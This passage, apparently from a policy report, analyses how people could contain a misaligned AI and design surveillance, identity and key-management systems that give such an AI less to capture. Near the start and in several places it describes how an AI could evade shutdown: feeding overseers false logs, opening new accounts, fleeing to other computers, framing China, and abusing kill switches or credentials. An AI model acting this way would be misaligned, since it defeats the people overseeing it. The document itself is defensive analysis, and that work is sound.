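4. The data centre's operator shuts down the site, unless the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
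5. The authorities order network companies to disconnect the site, but miss one of its connections.
6. The utility cuts off the electricity, but the site has backup power.

A developer might face one or two of these failures through bad luck, but a capable AI would try to cause all of them, for example by giving its overseers false logs while creating new accounts for itself.

The sixth step is weaker than it sounds. In two recent events, data centres kept running on their own power without grid power. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to backup generators during a heatwave so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The switch relieved the utilities without requiring the data centres to stop work.

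Some new sites will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. When a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours, it ran on diesel. To stop such a site, somebody also has to shut down the generators, probably in person.

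Colgan and colleagues still see a use for cutting power when a moderately dangerous AI is running at a known location and nobody can shut down its software. Cutting power is unlikely to work if the AI can move to other computers before officials detect it and issue an order. An escaped AI could also run at sites that are smaller and more numerous than the data centres where companies train frontier models.

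### Why nobody can easily switch off the internet

If an AI had already spread around the world, defenders would need measures with a much wider reach. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but thinks they are probably critical to any overall strategy.

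The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside, but the pulse might badly damage the power grid. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

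Another option is to release a specialized AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for and delete copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative. A hunter with enough freedom to beat the rogue AI might also escape human control. Vermin with a built-in kill switch would be easier to remove after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

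The remaining option is to shut down the internet, which would keep the AI from spreading further and stop its copies from coordinating. Vermeer examines three ways to do it.

| Target | How the shutdown would work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The largest network providers stop announcing which addresses they can reach, so traffic cannot find its way | Most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and the AI might set up other routes |
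| Names | The 12 organizations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which turns names into numeric addresses, switch them off | Other servers keep copies that last about a day, and an AI can use the numeric addresses |
| Physical connections | Workers disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the landing points of undersea cables | There are over 1,500 exchanges by one count, over 600 active or planned cables, and many satellite and private links |

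The names are the easiest target for the United States because nine of the 12 organizations have their headquarters there. But names exist mainly for people's convenience, so losing them might harm the defenders more than the AI. The physical connections are harder for an AI to get around. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt a significant majority of the traffic. That would greatly slow an AI but not cut it off completely.

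Even a partial shutdown would do serious harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, the armed forces and industrial plants all depend on the internet. The AI would also remain on the computers it had reached, and people would have to find and remove every copy while coordinating the work without the internet.

A global switch would make a shutdown easier, but nobody has built one, and the internet's designers had good reasons to make the internet hard to stop. Vermeer concludes that governments should coordinate before a crisis, so that many countries can take quick local action together instead of relying on one country to act everywhere.

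### Four rehearsals

RAND has also rehearsed such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, each with 11 to 14 players acting as senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organizations filled the rest.

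At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had since spread around the world and begun taking control of factories.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese military action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so an AI that planted false evidence of Chinese hacking might delay its own shutdown or start a conflict between the two countries best placed to stop it.

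Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. An operator can use a data centre's shut-off point before anyone has identified the attacker, which is an advantage over a military response.

All four groups wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but they thought the government had little ability to do this. It would need to know which machines were in use and get help from their manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players wanted physical switches, in case the AI had compromised the software. Two of the groups raised security and civil rights concerns about putting switches in so many products.

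Every group also recommended a response that would require companies, foreign governments and civil society to coordinate on a large scale. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network needed for that coordination. Its members wanted a separate system they could trust. A shutdown plan that relies on the existing telephone network could fail because the people carrying it out could not reach one another.

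Smith and colleagues report that many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but in the scenario the AI was already present worldwide. The exercises are better evidence of what experienced people would want in a crisis than of whether a shutdown would succeed. They also aren't independent support for the other two RAND-linked arguments about containment, because Vermeer helped write the report on the exercises and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before building on it.

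### Which layers to concentrate

The players wanted separate communications, which conflicts with the aim of leaving an AI nowhere to hide. Local networks, radios and satellite links let people keep talking when the central networks fail, but they also give an AI more computers to hide on and more ways to reach its copies. In at least one of the incidents of summer 2026, runaway bots used the internet to coordinate, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026).

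The conflict is less severe if one treats each layer separately, because people and AI systems need different things.

| Layer | Advantage of concentrating it | Advantage of dispersing it | Probably better for containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for advanced AI | Defenders have fewer sites to cut off | An AI that captures one site gains less | Concentrated |
| Credentials for AI agents | One command can revoke them all | A captured provider controls fewer agents | Concentrated, but separate from people's logins |
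| People's communications | One company can repair flaws quickly | Defenders can still reach one another | Dispersed |
| Cameras and population registries | None for cutting off an AI | An AI that captures one system learns less | Dispersed |

A network can be fast enough for people to exchange messages but too slow to be much use for copying an AI. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, transferring them takes a little over two hours on a fibre link that carries a gigabit per second. It would take 25 years on a radio link that carries 10 kilobits per second, but that link could send a message of 1,000 characters in less than a second. Defenders could therefore cut the fast links to a data centre and keep using slow ones to organize the shutdown.

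Copies of the AI already running elsewhere could also use slow links to exchange short messages, and the AI might imitate a defender. Giving people more phones and laptops adds places to hide pieces of a model. Concentrated computing also gives its owners power over everyone who needs it, as critics of chip rules have argued. Still, keeping advanced AI in a limited number of known sites while people have several independent ways to communicate seems better for containment than centralizing both or dispersing both.

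Defenders can also reduce their need to communicate. Gruetzemacher suggests that operators may need standing orders to shut down critical infrastructure if they cannot reach anyone in charge during an extreme emergency. Such orders would work without a telephone, but an AI could trigger them by cutting the lines, so they are safer for a data centre that trains models than for a power station that supplies a city.

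### Who controls the switch?

If defenders can turn off an AI with a switch, the AI could also use that switch against them. The security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria described a similar problem with electricity meters in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010). Energy companies were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart meters with a remote off switch. They wanted the switch mainly to move customers with unpaid bills to a prepayment tariff, but they could also use it to ration electricity during shortages.

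Before these meters, an attacker who wanted to black out a country had to disable power stations or transmission equipment, which companies were defending increasingly well. Companies had wanted a cheaper way to deal with unpaid bills, but Anderson and Fuloria warned that the meters also gave attackers another way to cause a national blackout. An attacker who obtained the cryptographic keys for commands and software updates could tell millions of meters to disconnect. If the attacker then replaced the keys, the company might be unable to restore power remotely, and technicians would have to visit the houses one by one.

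Anderson and Fuloria suggested safeguards including shared control of the switch, limits on how quickly anyone could disconnect large numbers of meters, and a local override. These would also make a switch for AI harder to misuse, but each has a drawback. A limit on the speed of disconnection would slow defenders as well as attackers, and an AI that controlled a data centre could use a local override to stay online.

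The rule that a compromised breaker should default to disconnection has a similar drawback. At a data centre that only trains AI, a false shutdown wastes money and research time. At a telephone company or a hospital's identity provider, disconnection may help the AI, which could cause it by damaging the breaker without taking control of it. The rule is therefore sensible for equipment that AI systems need and people can do without for a while, but dangerous for equipment that people need in order to respond to a loss of control.

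A switch that mostly affects AI can be worth having at a much higher risk of capture than one that also affects everybody else, as some invented figures illustrate. If people have a 50 per cent chance of regaining control without a switch, 75 per cent with a working one that mostly affects AI and 20 per cent if the AI captures it, the switch is worth having as long as the chance of capture is below about 45 per cent. A switch for the public telephone network might raise the chance of regaining control only to 55 per cent, because defenders would lose their telephones too. With the same 20 per cent chance after capture, it would be worth having only if the chance of capture were below about 14 per cent.

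Many data centres do not fit neatly into either group. A cloud region may run AI agents next to hospital records, police databases and the software that defenders use to look for intruders. Before anyone builds a shut-off switch for such a site, its owner should list the defenders' tools that the switch would disable and move them elsewhere.

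## Choosing a design with less to capture

A buyer can protect a surveillance system by guarding it better or by leaving less in it for an intruder to take. Better guarding may fail against an AI far more capable than the guards. Gruetzemacher argues that defenders do not have to outsmart a superintelligent system if their designs rely on physical and mathematical limits it cannot get around. Making fewer records relies on such a limit, because even a superintelligent AI cannot copy a record that does not exist.

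The buyer has six choices to make, roughly in this order: whether to collect the data at all, how soon to delete them, whether to process them on the device, whether to search separate databases instead of merging them, who must approve access, and what should keep working offline. The early choices matter most because they reduce the amount of data that needs protection.

### Collecting less and deleting sooner

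A town that wants to count the cars on a road can bury a wire loop in the surface, which senses metal but cannot read a license plate. A camera could do the same job if its software kept only the total, but a later update could make it read plates, and an AI that controlled the update channel could send that update. The loop's disadvantage is that it cannot help find a stolen car. Its protection also lasts only until a later council adds cameras.

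Police sometimes need a plate number only for a moment. A license plate reader can compare each plate with a list of wanted cars, alert officers to a match and discard the rest. New Hampshire law gives police three minutes to delete a plate that does not match. An AI that captured such a system could add an engineer's plate to the list and track her from then on, but it could not use the system to learn where she had been before.

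Early deletion helps less the longer an intruder stays. If a system keeps records for T days and the intruder stays for D days, the intruder can obtain about T + D days of records. Cutting retention from five years to a week reduces that total from 1,827 days to eight for a one-day intrusion, but only from 2,026 days to 207 for a 200-day intrusion, which is almost as long as the one at Vodafone Greece. Deletion therefore protects people best when the system's owner also notices intruders quickly.

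Investigators lose evidence when data is deleted early. Police in Providence found 14 sightings of the Brown University suspect's car over about two weeks. If the sightings were evenly spread, a one-week retention limit would have erased about half of them.

Deletion often fails because copies survive in a backup, a vendor's cloud or another department's files. The owner can encrypt each day's records with a separate key and destroy the key on schedule, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. This doesn't protect records that somebody has already exported in readable form. An AI in control of the system could also secretly stop the deletions, so the owner should occasionally try to recover a record that ought to be gone.

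### Analysing video on the camera

A camera with its own processor can analyse video and send only the result, such as a message that somebody entered a loading bay at 2:14 a.m. If the video never leaves the camera, there is no central video archive to capture.

This is already an ordinary commercial product. Axis, a Swedish company ranked second among camera makers in JVSG's figures, includes software called AXIS Object Analytics on many of its cameras. It detects and counts people and vehicles on the camera itself. But these cameras can also stream and record video, and many buyers want recordings. A buyer who wants the protection has to turn off streaming and make sure the supplier cannot turn it back on.

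On-device analysis makes it harder to answer new questions later. If a camera sends out only a count of people, nobody can go back and search last Tuesday's video for a man in a red jacket. The camera could keep encrypted video on a memory card for a few days and release a clip when a judge orders it, but a burglar who stole the camera would take the evidence too.

The weak point is often the software that manages the cameras. In 2025, researchers at the security company Claroty found flaws in Axis's management software that could have let an attacker take over a server and the cameras it controlled. They counted more than 6,500 such servers exposed to the internet. Axis issued fixes, but any design that puts many cameras under one server has the same weakness. Even if a thousand cameras each process their own video, an AI that took over their server could make them all start streaming. At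 four megabits a second each, they would send four gigabits a second in total, which a network engineer might notice.

### Searching databases without merging them

Suppose a detective wants to know whether anyone who rented a certain van also has a firearms licence. An agency could copy the rental and licence records into one database, or it could leave them where they are and query each database separately. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets the holders of two databases find the names that appear in both without revealing the rest to each other.

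Separate databases make bulk copying harder. An intruder might copy a merged register of ten million people overnight. If each login could look up only 1,000 people a day, copying the register would take 27 years with one stolen login and 100 days with 100 logins. The limit would not protect an engineer whose name the AI already had, because a single query could find her.

Investigators lose speed and some ability to search for patterns they did not anticipate. The protection also fails if all queries pass through one gateway and the databases accept its queries without checking them, since an AI that controlled the gateway could run any query without limit. Each database therefore needs to enforce its own limit and keep its own log.

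European policy is moving in more than one direction. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Europol, the EU's police agency, assessed the opportunities and challenges of encrypted computing in *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement* (2026). Meanwhile, a new proposal would give Europol unprecedented access to personal data related to cross-border investigations, according to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026).

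### Requiring several people to approve

Threshold authorization requires at least *k* of *n* separate parties to approve an action. An owner can write this rule into ordinary software, but an administrator could then change the software. Dividing a cryptographic key among the parties can enforce the rule more firmly, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979.

The simplest version lets any two keyholders recover a secret that neither could recover alone. Suppose the secret is 7. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first keyholder gets the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 10. The second gets 13 and the third gets 16. Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so a single keyholder cannot work out the secret, which is the line's height at *x* = 0. But the first and third keyholders together can work out that the line rises by 6 in two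 steps, or 3 per step, and subtract 3 from 10 to get 7.

To require five keyholders, the owner uses a curve with five unknown numbers:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴

The secret is *s*, and the owner chooses the other four numbers at random. Nine keyholders receive the values f(1) to f(9). Any five values determine the curve and therefore the secret, while four fit every possible secret equally well. (For this to be exactly true, the arithmetic has to use remainders after division by a large prime number.)

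If the keyholders put their shares together on one computer, that computer briefly holds the whole key, and an AI that controls it can keep a copy. Newer threshold schemes avoid this. Each keyholder uses their share to calculate part of a signature or decryption, and a computer combines these parts, so nobody assembles the key.

The protection can be very strong. If an AI has an independent chance *p* of compromising each keyholder, its chance of compromising enough of them is:

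P(capture) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* keyholders from *n*. With nine keyholders, five needed and a 10 per cent chance of compromising each, the chance of capture is about 0.0009, or one in 1,100. With a single keyholder, it would be one in ten.

### When the keyholders share a flaw

That calculation assumes that the keyholders fail independently. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that one shared flaw compromises all nine, the chance of capture rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0009, or about 0.051, which is 57 times as high. Requiring seven approvals instead of five would barely help, because almost all the risk comes from the shared flaw.

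Using different software helps more. In the last two rows of this table, each software system has an independent 5 per cent chance of a flaw that compromises everyone who uses it.

| Arrangement | Chance of capture |
|---|---|
| One keyholder, no shared flaw | 0.1 |
| Five of nine, no shared flaw | 0.0009 |
| Five of nine, all on the same software | 0.051 |
| Five of nine, split evenly among three software systems | 0.023 |
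| Five of nine, each on different software | 0.005 |

Using three systems cuts the risk by only about half, because a flaw in one gives the AI three keyholders and it then needs only two more. Using nine cuts the risk by about 90 per cent, but would mean maintaining all nine.

Estonia discovered a shared flaw of this kind in 2017. The keys were highly dispersed, since each citizen held their own on an identity card. But the chips in about 760,000 cards had generated their keys with the same faulty code, so an attacker with enough computing power could have worked out the secret keys from the public ones. The government suspended the affected certificates and had cardholders update them.

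Keyholders can also share a flaw through the AI models they use. Suppose nine agencies each hold a share of a key, and each uses an AI assistant to check requests before an official approves them. If the assistants are copies of one misaligned model, they might all recommend approving the same harmful request without communicating. Nine models from different companies would be safer, but similar training might still give them similar faults, as Demski pointed out in the debate over AI 2027. It would help if some keyholders checked requests without AI, for instance by visiting the person who made the request.

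The keyholders also need independent information. If all nine look at the same falsified log, five honest people may approve an AI's request. Similarly, a town should not count nine officers who use one login provider as nine keyholders.

Threshold authorization takes time and can lock out the defenders. If each keyholder is unreachable 20 per cent of the time, a rule requiring five of nine fails about 2 per cent of the time, and one requiring eight of nine fails 56 per cent. An AI trying to block an action would have to disable five keyholders under the first rule but only two under the second. A buyer might therefore set a high threshold for opening an archive and a lower one for revoking an AI agent's credentials. Keyholders who receive dozens of requests a day may also start approving them out of habit.

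Multiparty control can also restrain AI developers. Sastry and colleagues list it among the ways to prevent risky training runs, since no single company or official could then start one alone.

### Keeping some functions offline

If a system needs approval from the centre before every action, whoever controls the centre can stop everything. For example, if a hospital's doors open only when a remote identity provider confirms a badge, an AI that captured the provider could shut out the staff. Door readers that store a signed list of badges could keep working without the provider while the list remained valid.

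The hospital would lose some control over stolen badges. If the readers fetch a new list once a day, a thief could use a badge for up to a day after its owner reported it stolen. A longer interval would protect the staff from longer outages but give the thief more time.

Offline functions can also fail because nobody has tested them. A list may have expired, or the one employee who knows the emergency password may have left. The only reliable test is to disconnect the central service for an hour and see what stops. Equipment that only AI systems need, however, should usually stop when it loses contact, like the circuit breakers for data centres.

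### Encrypted messaging and built-in access

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The messaging app Signal works this way and keeps very few records. When an American grand jury subpoenaed Signal's developer in 2016, the developer could supply only the dates when a user had joined and last connected. An AI that captured Signal's servers could not read old messages there, but it could begin watching who connected.

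An AI could also stop messages from arriving. Signal runs partly on Amazon's computers, and it went down when they failed in October 2025. Encryption therefore keeps an AI from reading the defenders' plans but does not guarantee that the defenders can communicate. It also does not keep the plans secret if the AI controls a phone, where the messages are readable, or can send every phone a malicious update.

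Governments have long asked companies to build in a way for police to read encrypted data. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, call this "exceptional access" and give several technical reasons against it. Messaging services use forward secrecy, deleting each decryption key right after use so that a thief who steals a key later cannot read earlier messages. Exceptional access would require somebody to keep a way to decrypt them. It would also add complicated features to software written by hundreds of thousands of developers, and these features would be hard to test because police would use them secretly.

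Their argument about concentrated targets is the most relevant to AI. Whoever held the keys to everybody's data would be worth attacking, and anyone who stole the keys would have the same access as the police. Security engineers would normally keep such keys offline or split them among several keyholders (threshold authorization), but Abelson and colleagues point out that police want access too quickly for either to be practical. Threshold authorization is therefore hard to use for the keys that most need it.

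They also asked whether a British developer with Chinese users would have to give China's police the same access. Chinese law requires telecom operators and internet providers to give the authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

The paper challenges officials to publish exact technical requirements that outsiders can examine. It does not prove that every possible design would be unsafe, but the break-ins at Vodafone Greece and the American carriers show that intruders do target access built for the police.

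Police object that encryption stops companies from doing two things police need: handing over a suspect's data under lawful authority and finding illegal activity on their own platforms. The European Police Chiefs made this argument in a joint declaration in April 2024. According to Britain's National Crime Agency, the 32 chiefs said encryption would make it harder to prosecute crimes such as child sexual abuse, human trafficking and terrorism.

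Access built into a messaging service has to cover all its users before anyone knows who the suspects will be, whereas a warrant for one house does not require a key that opens every house. This difference counts against a related argument by a British government spokesperson, that a judge can authorize access to a criminal's home, parcel or car and "the online world is no different" (Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

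However, the police are right about the drawbacks. A company that cannot read messages cannot report the abuse images in them. Officers can still seize a suspect's phone or hack into it, but they have to know whom to suspect, and investigating each person takes longer.

Client-side scanning is meant to avoid this conflict. The phone compares images with a list of known abuse material before encrypting them. A group of security researchers argued in 2021 that this amounts to bulk interception spread over every device, while the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organization, calls the matching technology effective and privacy-preserving. A central organization still controls the list, and an AI that could add to it might find everyone who had received a particular image, such as a diagram of a shutdown plan.

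As of early December 2026, EU negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from their permanent rules on scanning. Interim rules allow companies to voluntarily scan other messages until 3 April 2028. The scope of the scanning was still in dispute, and the next negotiating session was due on 8 December.

In Britain the conflict concerns stored data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even under a legal order. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025 after the government served it a secret notice. Britain later narrowed its demand to British users, and Apple challenged that too (Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*).

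On 19 November 2026 a tribunal confirmed for the first time that the notice exists. It has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and Martin reports that the hearing on that is due in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn on the feature as of 21 November, according to anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

### Proving one fact at a time

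The EU digital identity wallet is a phone app that stores credentials, which are facts about a person, each signed by the organization that vouches for it. Someone buying wine online could prove that he is over 18 without showing his name or address. The shop sends his phone a random number, and the phone signs it with a key that cannot leave the phone's secure hardware. The shop checks this signature and the one on the credential.

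The shop does not have to contact the organization that issued the credential, so no central service needs to see each use the way an identity provider sees each login. The wallet must also work in person without an internet connection.

If the buyer showed the same credential everywhere, shops could compare their records and track him. The wallet can therefore hold a batch of single-use copies, each with its own key (Rufini and Visconti, 2026, *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture*). This does not protect him if the issuer shares its records with the shops, because the issuer may know which copies it gave him. An AI that captured both sets of records might reconstruct where he had used the wallet.

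A zero-knowledge proof would give better protection. It proves to the shop that the buyer holds a valid credential saying he is over 18, without revealing the credential or its signature. According to *Clear Human Web* (2026), the software library behind the EU's reference wallet offers such proofs as an option, but the reference app does not enable them.

The single-use keys also created a security problem. Rufini and Visconti imagine an employer who asks for an identity card and a university degree. Alice has the identity card and Bob has the degree. A program they control presents both credentials together, and each person's phone signs for that person's credential. Since the keys are unrelated, the employer cannot tell that they belong to two people. The attack worked against the European Commission's reference software, typically in less than 0.2 seconds. An AI with human helpers could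 combine the helpers' credentials in the same way.

Their remedy is an extra credential certifying that certain keys came from the same phone. The user chooses which of the linked keys to reveal, so shops still cannot connect separate visits. The extra check takes the shop about 0.42 milliseconds. In this case, the buyer of a system can have better security without giving up much privacy or speed.

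Users may still reveal too much. Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets*, gave 1,002 people simulated requests from websites. About 20 per cent gave their official identity to news sites, which had no good reason to ask for it. Showing users what experts recommended cut mistakes from about 15 per cent to 7 per cent. Participants could not choose to reveal only part of a credential, so real users might disclose less.

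Websites will have to register which facts they intend to request, and the wallet will reject requests for anything else. But Zingg and colleagues expect that hundreds of thousands of websites may register, too many to check whether each one needs what it asks for. If many of them collect full identities, they could recreate much of the data that the wallet was supposed to keep dispersed.

The wallet also leaves the issuers powerful. An AI with an issuer's signing key could create false identities, and one that controlled the issuer could refuse to replace an engineer's single-use copies when they ran out. The EU requires that wallet use be voluntary and that other ways to prove identity remain available, which would give her some protection.

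Most Europeans do not have the wallet yet. Only three of the 27 member states had launched one by mid-September 2026 (Euronews' *EU digital wallet*, 2026). A Latvian official said in December that practically no country would meet the 24 December deadline, and the Commission was still working on the certification requirements (Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026).

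Germany plans to release its app in January 2027. In *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, a statement to the German parliament, Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026) of the digital rights group epicenter.works said the country's bill lacked essential safeguards and urged lawmakers to revise it.

### The case against dispersal

Small towns are slow to install fixes, which matters more when there are many towns. If each of 200 towns had a one-in-30 chance of installing an urgent fix on any given day, about 158 would still be vulnerable after a week, and an AI could attack all of them at once.

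Dispersal can also hide an attack. If an intruder tries one stolen password in each of 200 towns within an hour, each town sees a single failed login and has no reason to worry. A security team that could see all the logs would notice 200 failures with the same password.

Decentralizing may also weaken accountability. A national system can have a full-time inspector and one set of rules that journalists and courts can examine. Distributing power among 200 police departments does not help much if nobody supervises them, and in a small department the person who administers the cameras may be the only one who reads the log of who used them.

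Towns can recover some of these advantages without merging their data. They could send their login records, but not their plate records, to a shared security team that can issue warnings but not commands. An intruder who captured the team would learn which officers had logged in and when, which is much less useful than a map of everyone's movements.

A common supplier could still prepare the fixes, but several outside reviewers would have to sign each update before any camera accepted it, and the supplier would send it to a few towns first. CrowdStrike's faulty update would have done far less damage if a small group of computers had received it before the rest. Both restrictions delay urgent repairs, so the towns would need a faster procedure for emergencies. An AI might try to create an emergency so that it could use that procedure.

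### When a central system is safer

Separate town databases make it harder for an AI to watch a whole country, but the AI may need to capture only one issuer to create false identities.

The EU wallet has this weakness, because services in every member state are supposed to accept credentials from all the others. If each of 27 national issuers had an independent 1 per cent chance of being captured by an AI, the chance of at least one being captured would be about 24 per cent. A single issuer with a 5 per cent chance of capture would be safer by that measure, but it would be harder to replace. With 27 issuers, other countries could stop trusting a captured one and continue using the remaining 26.

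| What the AI wants | What it has to capture | Design that makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| One person's movements in one town | One system | The best-defended system, which may be central |
| A whole country's movements | Most local systems | Separate databases with short retention |
| False identities | Any issuer that others trust | Few issuers, each with several independent keyholders |
| The power to lock everyone out | The central service, if everything depends on it | Local functions that work offline |

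A well-defended central system is likely to be safer than many neglected ones when breaking into any one of them could do most of the damage. The central system needs staff who monitor it day and night, few stored records, and keyholders who use different software and AI models. Even then, a later government could lawfully take it over, so the owner should keep only data that would be acceptable for that government to have.

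A small police department can sometimes combine the two approaches. It could rent storage from a large company that repairs its software quickly, encrypt the records before uploading them, and keep the keys itself. The company could not search the records, so the department would have to search them on its own computers. An AI that captured the company could delete or withhold the records, but it could not read them without also obtaining the department's keys.

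## Weighing costs and benefits for one system

A redesign costs money and may give up something useful, so a buyer first needs to know whether the system adds to the danger at all. A break-even test compares the help a misaligned AI would get from the system with the help people would get in preventing a takeover, meaning a loss of control in which an AI seizes power from people. It uses four numbers, all for the same period, such as the life of a contract:

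- *p* is the chance that a misaligned AI attempts a takeover.
- *c* is the chance that this AI captures the system.
- *g* is the rise in its chance of success if it does.
- *b* is the reduction in the chance of a takeover that the system provides by helping people detect or contain an AI.

The system adds risk when:

p × c × g > b

The numbers in the following examples are illustrative. For a city camera network, suppose p is 0.05, c is 0.4 and g is 0.05. Multiplying them gives an added risk of 0.001. Street cameras do very little to find or stop an AI, so b might be 0.00001. The network then adds 100 times as much risk as it removes, so it fails the test.

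A chip registry would help an AI much less, because it does not show where anyone lives or travels. If g is 0.005 and the other inputs stay the same, the added risk is 0.0001. If the registry also lowers the chance of a takeover by 0.002, it removes 20 times as much risk as it adds, and it passes. (A captured registry would stop helping the defenders. Multiplying b by the 60 per cent chance that the AI fails to capture it gives 0.0012, which is still a clear pass.)

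A g of 0.05 is far too high for an ordinary town. If each of 200 towns added 0.001, the total would be 0.2, four times the chance that an AI attempts a takeover. A g of 0.05 is more plausible for a network that lets an attacker search cameras across much of the country. With the same p, c and b, the cameras would break even at a g of 0.0005, and the g for one town could easily be higher or lower than that.

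### What a redesign changes

Suppose the city stops sharing its cameras with other cities and requires several keyholders to approve searches of old records. This lowers c from 0.4 to 0.1 but halves b. Dividing the chip registry among several agencies might have the same effect on c and b, because inspectors would take longer to match the records.

| Design | c | Added risk | b | Net change in the chance of takeover |
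|---|---|---|---|---|
| City cameras, original | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | +0.00099 |
| City cameras, redesigned | 0.1 | 0.00025 | 0.000005 | +0.000245 |
| Chip registry, original | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | −0.0019 |
| Chip registry, redesigned | 0.1 | 0.000025 | 0.001 | −0.000975 |

The redesign cuts the risk added by the cameras by three quarters, but they still fail. The registry still passes after its redesign, but the redesign was a mistake because it halved a large benefit to reduce a small danger. A redesign of this kind is worthwhile when p × g × (the fall in c) is greater than the fall in b. For the registry, b would have to fall by less than about 4 per cent.

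Deleting records sooner mainly lowers g, since an AI that gets in finds less to use. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) reports that Flock Safety cut its standard retention period for plate records from a month to a week in August 2026, and that the company said about 90 per cent of searches already happened within a week of collection. An intruder who stayed for one day would get about eight days of records instead of 31, while the police would lose roughly a tenth of their searches. That looks like a good trade, but customers can still choose a longer period. Flock will also keep records for longer when an officer ties a search to a case number. The ACLU warns that if this preserves everything a search covers, not just the matches, the network could keep its records indefinitely.

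### Which inputs matter most

Doubling p, c or g doubles the added risk, so the arithmetic gives them equal weight. But p usually has no effect on whether a system passes. A system can only prevent a takeover that would otherwise have happened, so anyone who doubles their estimate of p should normally double b as well. If b is written as p × d, where d is the benefit per expected attempt, p cancels out and the system adds risk when:

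c × g > d

In the examples, c × g is 0.02 and d is 0.0002 for the cameras. For the chip registry, c × g is 0.002 and d is 0.04. Two people who disagree completely about how likely a takeover attempt is can therefore agree about which of these systems would make an attempt more dangerous, though they will still disagree about how much money to spend on fixing that system.

This is fortunate, because nobody can estimate p precisely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median answer was 5 per cent, but the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The surveyed probability also differs from p because it excludes failed attempts and includes disasters that no AI intended.

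Kauk asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged only from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. A buyer should not treat this agreement as a measurement, because the models probably learned from many of the same texts, including published surveys of experts.

Forecasts also depend on how fast AI improves and on the wording of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1 per cent chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and 5 per cent if it was rapid. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an earlier survey in which two descriptions of highly capable AI produced median arrival dates more than 69 years apart.

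The other inputs decide whether a system passes, and they are hardly better known. Security testers can measure part of c, but their results go out of date within months. Nobody has measured g, and a realistic experiment would be too dangerous to run. Estimates of b for population surveillance have to rely on evidence about terrorists and thieves. A buyer should therefore look for a wide margin, because a system that passed or failed by a factor of two would be too close to call. In the examples, the cameras would still fail if the estimate of c × g were 50 times too high, and the registry would still pass if the estimate of its benefit were ten times too high.

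### Interception, identity and pathogen sensors

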